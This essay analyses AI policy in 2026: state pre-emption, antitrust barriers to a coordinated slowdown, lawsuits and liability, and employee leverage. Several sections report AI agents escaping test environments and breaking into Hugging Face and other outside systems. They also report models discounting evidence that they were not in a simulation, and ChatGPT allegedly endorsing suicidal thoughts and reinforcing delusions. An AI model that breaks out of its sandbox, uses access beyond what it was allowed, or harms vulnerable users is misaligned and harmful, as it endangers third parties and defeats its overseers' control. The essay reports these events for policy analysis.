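This division is the one developers have most reason to want. They can switch off a chatbot feature in one state. But while carmakers could build two versions of a car, AI developers can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for California, so the strictest state law on training would in practice govern their models everywhere.

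But AI developers have less to gain from displacing the state laws now in force than carmakers had in 2009. Carmakers accepted a demanding national standard to escape a California rule that would have forced them to redesign their fleets. The state frontier safety laws mainly require disclosure, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already support them. We expect companies to offer only mild federal duties in exchange for pre-emption of these laws, which is roughly what the draft contains. If a state passed a real limit on training or release, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025, companies might accept much stricter federal duties to have it pre-empted.

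Developers' allies have also tried to get pre-emption without giving anything in return. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a ban to the defense bill failed. Gun makers had no reason to bargain because they won immunity without making concessions, but these failures suggest that AI developers will have to bargain for pre-emption.

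Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to Obernolte and Trahan's draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that grew out of the draft, is still meant to create uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

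### Why a developer may want a limit but refuse to go first

Anthropic once committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. It removed that commitment in February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the company's promises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company favored a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. Anthropic's voluntary delays since then have been short.

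This looks like hypocrisy, but it can be consistent. Suppose that a developer's executives believe that the race could end in a disaster that wipes out the company along with much else. All of these numbers are invented:

| Who slows down | Profit without a disaster | Chance of disaster | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 20 percent | 80 |
| Everybody | 90 | 10 percent | 81 |
| Only this developer | 60 | 19 percent | 49 |
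| Everybody except this developer | 120 | 11 percent | 107 |

The developer slightly prefers a common slowdown to a race. It loses badly by slowing alone, because it gives up sales and hardly makes anyone safer. A promise to slow down isn't enough because, as the last row shows, each company does best by racing ahead once the others have slowed. The developer and everyone who has to trust it therefore need a way to catch cheaters.

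Private companies usually can't legally make that kind of arrangement. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less or improve their products more slowly, even when the stated reason is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding by engineers would endanger the public. In a closer precedent, the Justice Department accused carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt.

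Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself but argue that a joint slowdown would give them less for their money. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a contract, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage anything more specific.

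Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "at least enable" talks between the companies. The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's suspicion has some basis, because companies allowed to coordinate on speed might find it easier to coordinate on prices. But a slowdown that bound only the companies that agreed to it would help their other competitors catch up.

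A law would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies may lobby together for legislation, and obeying a limit Congress sets on the pace of development is not a conspiracy. Antitrust law therefore gives developers that want a common slowdown a reason to ask for a binding rule. CFC makers and carmakers had other reasons to ask for one.

But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. DuPont had the same problem with European producers and supported a treaty partly because it covered them. Verifying compliance with an AI treaty would probably be harder. Inspectors can find a large data center, but they can't tell from outside whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the scale of the infrastructure would also complicate enforcement.

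The decision rule shows how much foreign competition could matter. In this example, a developer earns 100 with no rule and 40 under a harsh one, and opposing a moderate rule costs it 5. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the risk of disaster.

| Moderate rule on offer | Profit under it | Chance of the harsh rule needed for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Binds developers in every country | 90 | 8 percent |
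| Binds American developers only | 70 | 42 percent |
| Binds American developers only, and replaces state laws that had cut the 100 to 90 | 70 | 30 percent |

Pre-emption helps in this example, but far less than covering foreign competitors does. In late 2026 the president opposed strict rules, so a developer could reasonably have put the chance of a harsh rule well below 30 percent. On these assumptions, the developer would reject a slowdown that applied only to American companies but might accept one that also bound Chinese companies.

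## Whether lawsuits or a loss of trust could move AI developers

The White House opposed strict limits on AI in late 2026, so any strong pressure on developers had to come from elsewhere. State attorneys general and bereaved families were suing OpenAI, and some researchers were accusing their employers of recklessness. The lawsuits so far threatened only a small part of the leading companies' value. The loss of trust was easier to see among politicians and employees than among customers or investors.

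### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which include wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. Other families have also sued. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a case in which the plaintiffs blame OpenAI's GPT-4o for the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, who was 23.

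In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of these cases in San Francisco. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026), a firm that represents some of the families, filed three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

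To win on strict liability, a family has to show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI was careless, as it would in a negligence claim. Causation is probably the hardest part of either claim, because OpenAI can point to a user's earlier illness or to the user's own decision, much as cigarette companies pointed to the smoker's decision to smoke.

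That defense is weaker when the victim wasn't the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to a lawsuit, ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI has failed to stop the suit (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

The states' case is easier to prove in one respect, because they rely largely on consumer protection laws and can win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without tracing a particular death to ChatGPT. In the 1990s, state governments avoided the tobacco companies' defense that smokers chose to smoke in a similar way, but they also had large Medicaid costs to recover, and the states suing OpenAI have no comparable loss.

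| Plaintiffs | First filed | Main allegation | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and users | August 2025 | A defective product caused deaths and mental illness | Damages |
| Florida | June 2026 | OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's risks | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | ChatGPT endangers children, and OpenAI misled consumers | Penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT |
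| California | November 2026 | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | $2,500 per violation, surrender of profits, changes to its practices |

Florida also sued Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Of the eight states that sued in October, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), so a Republican president's opposition to AI rules hasn't stopped his party's state officials from suing. Some of the eight also want judges to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can demonstrate their alignment with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). That would restrain development, whereas most of the other demands concern how ChatGPT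 treats its users. A state judge seems unlikely to impose such a restriction in a consumer protection case, but OpenAI has to consider the possibility.

California is suing OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If both figures count the same kind of incident, they are strong evidence that the company misled the public.

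Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which under California law means interfering with rights a community shares. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### How much is at stake

Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the 1997 tobacco offer would have cost the companies perhaps 40 percent of what their American business would have been worth without lawsuits. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its share offering in November, and 40 percent of that would be $600 billion.

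Nobody has won anything close to that from an AI developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, roughly its revenue for that quarter. A year later it was taking in that much about every eight days. A company growing this fast can outgrow liabilities that would once have threatened it, whereas the tobacco companies' American sales were shrinking.

Meta's settlement over teenagers and social media is larger. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The payment is less than a tenth of Meta's yearly revenue.

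The penalties in California depend on how the court counts violations by the two OpenAI entities that Bonta sued. If it counts one violation per entity for each of the 80 incidents, the total is $400,000. If it counts one per entity for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. A court order could hurt OpenAI more than either penalty. If a judge made the company prove that its test environments were secure before it ran its strongest models, that requirement could delay its research by months.

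Meta's settlement may also show how a lawsuit against one company could lead to a rule for its whole industry, since a company that expects a court to restrict it has good reason to want the same restrictions on its rivals. The new safety measures bound only Meta, and it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it would work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

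### Share offerings and insurance

Anthropic's offering raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It gave the company more money to pay damages and created a new group of possible plaintiffs. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a safety incident cut a $1.5 trillion company's value by 10 percent, shareholders would lose $150 billion, far more than the families could plausibly claim.

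But shareholders can sue a company for hiding a risk, not simply for taking it, so their suits mostly encourage companies to write longer warnings. Shareholders may also oppose restraint. Finnegan and Meckling found that listed companies resisted climate policy more than private ones did, which suggests this.

Insurers could make developers more careful, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does with reactor operators, but many are declining AI risk instead of pricing it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude it. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

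These policies mostly cover businesses that use AI, which then have a reason to ask the developer to bear their losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic has made some promises of this kind with no upper limit. Anthropic also disclosed there that its insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement, and that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

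An insurer that refuses to write a policy can't attach safety conditions to it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to help build a working market for AI insurance. Allen aims to speed up the use of AI, but such a market would also let insurers charge careless developers more.

### Whether liability can price a catastrophe

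Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers take too much risk because other people would bear most of the harm. He would hold developers strictly liable for that harm. A regulator has to know which precautions work before requiring them, whereas a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out for itself.

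A large enough disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it or leave nobody to sue. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and requiring them to carry insurance.

An example with invented numbers shows how large those damages might have to be. Suppose a project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $20 trillion, so the expected harm is $20 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected cost is only $1 billion. Suppose the project also has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a break-in that does $10 million of damage. To make the company bear the other $19 billion of expected harm, courts would have to add $380 billion to the damages for the break-in.

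American courts would not do this under present law. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damage, or $100 million in this case. Weil recognizes that the law on punitive damages would have to change and thinks legislatures could change it.

The Hugging Face break-in was close to the kind of accident Weil had in mind. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or data. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Ordinary damages would be based on the access to those five datasets, not on the risk of the larger harm Amodei feared.

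Lawsuits are also slow. Amodei thought such a swarm might be possible within 6 to 12 months. The Raine family's suit was already 15 months old at the start of December, and families still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). The prospect of a lawsuit can change a company's behavior long before a verdict, as it did with tobacco, but only if the company expects to still exist when it would have to pay damages.

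### Bills to limit liability, and Zuckerberg's argument

Developers would have less reason to bargain if legislators simply protected them, as Congress protected gun makers. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters such as mass deaths or $1 billion in damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. (The Illinois measure that OpenAI now lists among those it supports is a different one, SB 315.)

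The tobacco companies had offered to give up most of their advertising in exchange for legal protection. SB 3444 would protect a developer from the largest claims in exchange for disclosure, which OpenAI was coming to accept anyway. The bill would also remove the liability that Weil's argument depends on.

An older precedent for limiting liability when insurers can't cover the worst case comes from nuclear power. In 1957 Congress capped what nuclear operators would have to pay for an accident, but it also made them buy as much insurance as the market offered. They already needed a federal license to run a reactor, whereas AI developers in the United States need no license.

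Mark Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown in September, writing that companies already face "significant liability" for harm and can set a safe pace by themselves (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also thinks customers will reject agents that don't do what they ask (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026).

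This argument is reasonable for defects that customers notice and courts can assess damages for. It is much weaker for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, or one that mainly hurts people who never bought the product. For example, Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in. Meta's history doesn't support the argument either. States first sued Meta over teenagers in 2023, and it agreed to the new protections only in 2026, during a trial. It then wanted its competitors to follow, although Zuckerberg says each company can act alone.

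### From the break-in to the September statements

The loss of trust in developers came to a head over about eight weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its AI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face |
| Late July | Altman says developers may need to slow down voluntarily |
| July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic discloses four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems |
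| August 26 | OpenAI reports that the models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announces that he is leaving the industry |
| The same week | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opens an investigation into OpenAI |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agree |

Anthropic's incidents also happened during security tests. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, so distrust could easily spread to the whole industry, as it did in the chemical industry after Bhopal.

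The break-in probably explains part of what the chief executives said. Amodei cited it in his essay, and Altman raised the idea of slowing down within about ten days of disclosing the break-in. But Anthropic had already raised the idea in June, so the break-in can't have started that company's change of position. Amodei's other reason, the speed-up in AI research, would have applied anyway. The break-in seems to explain the timing of the statements and OpenAI's change of position better than it explains Anthropic's change.

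There is also little evidence that the companies were losing business. Anthropic completed its record share offering three days after California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. When Anthropic announced its training delay on November 30, Amodei said the company was not responding to any specific security incident. A chief executive might say that even if it were untrue, but Anthropic's strong share price makes it easier to believe.

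Politicians reacted more than investors did. Besides Hawley's investigation, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, and Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, told AP that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", and the break-in, which exposed five datasets, may not have been serious enough to count as one.

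Public opinion already favored AI rules before these events. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development. Since the survey predates the break-in, it can't show that the incidents reduced public trust in developers. It also doesn't show how many people would base their vote on the issue. Developers could tolerate this opinion in 2025, when they were mainly asking for fewer state laws.

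### Whether employees have more leverage

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI research.

A chemical plant could keep running if a few of its scientists resigned. The DuPont scientists who helped turn the company against unlimited CFC production persuaded their managers, and there is no sign that they threatened to leave. Frontier AI developers depend on a small number of researchers whom any competitor would be glad to hire. When one of them moves to a more careful company, the less careful one loses their knowledge to a rival. In the decision rule, this gives a developer more to lose by opposing restraint.

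Technology workers have used this kind of leverage before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

The second example shows that employees can have strong leverage but don't always use it to push for caution. OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their shares at a high price, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Like other investors, employees with valuable shares stand to lose money from a slowdown. A researcher who quits in protest also leaves the decisions to colleagues who are less worried. And as AI does more of the research, companies will need fewer researchers and have less to fear from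 a walkout.

The strongest recent sign of pressure from staff came on November 24, when Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Six days later, Anthropic announced its training delay and said it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

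The order of events is consistent with employees having forced the pause, but managers who had seen the same test results might have decided to pause without any pressure. The petition is similarly ambiguous evidence of employee pressure, because Amodei signed it too. In his November essay he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Some of the insiders Axios described already want training to stop, so it matters a great deal whose belief counts as Anthropic's.

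Better evidence of leverage would be a company giving in, after resignations or a credible threat of them, to a demand its leaders had publicly rejected. Meta would be a good place to look, since Zuckerberg refuses a coordinated slowdown. It would also help to know whether less careful developers have to pay more to hire the same people, or whether candidates turn them down over safety. The companies' internal messages might settle the question, and the suits against OpenAI could eventually make some of them public, as the tobacco suits did with Philip Morris's files.
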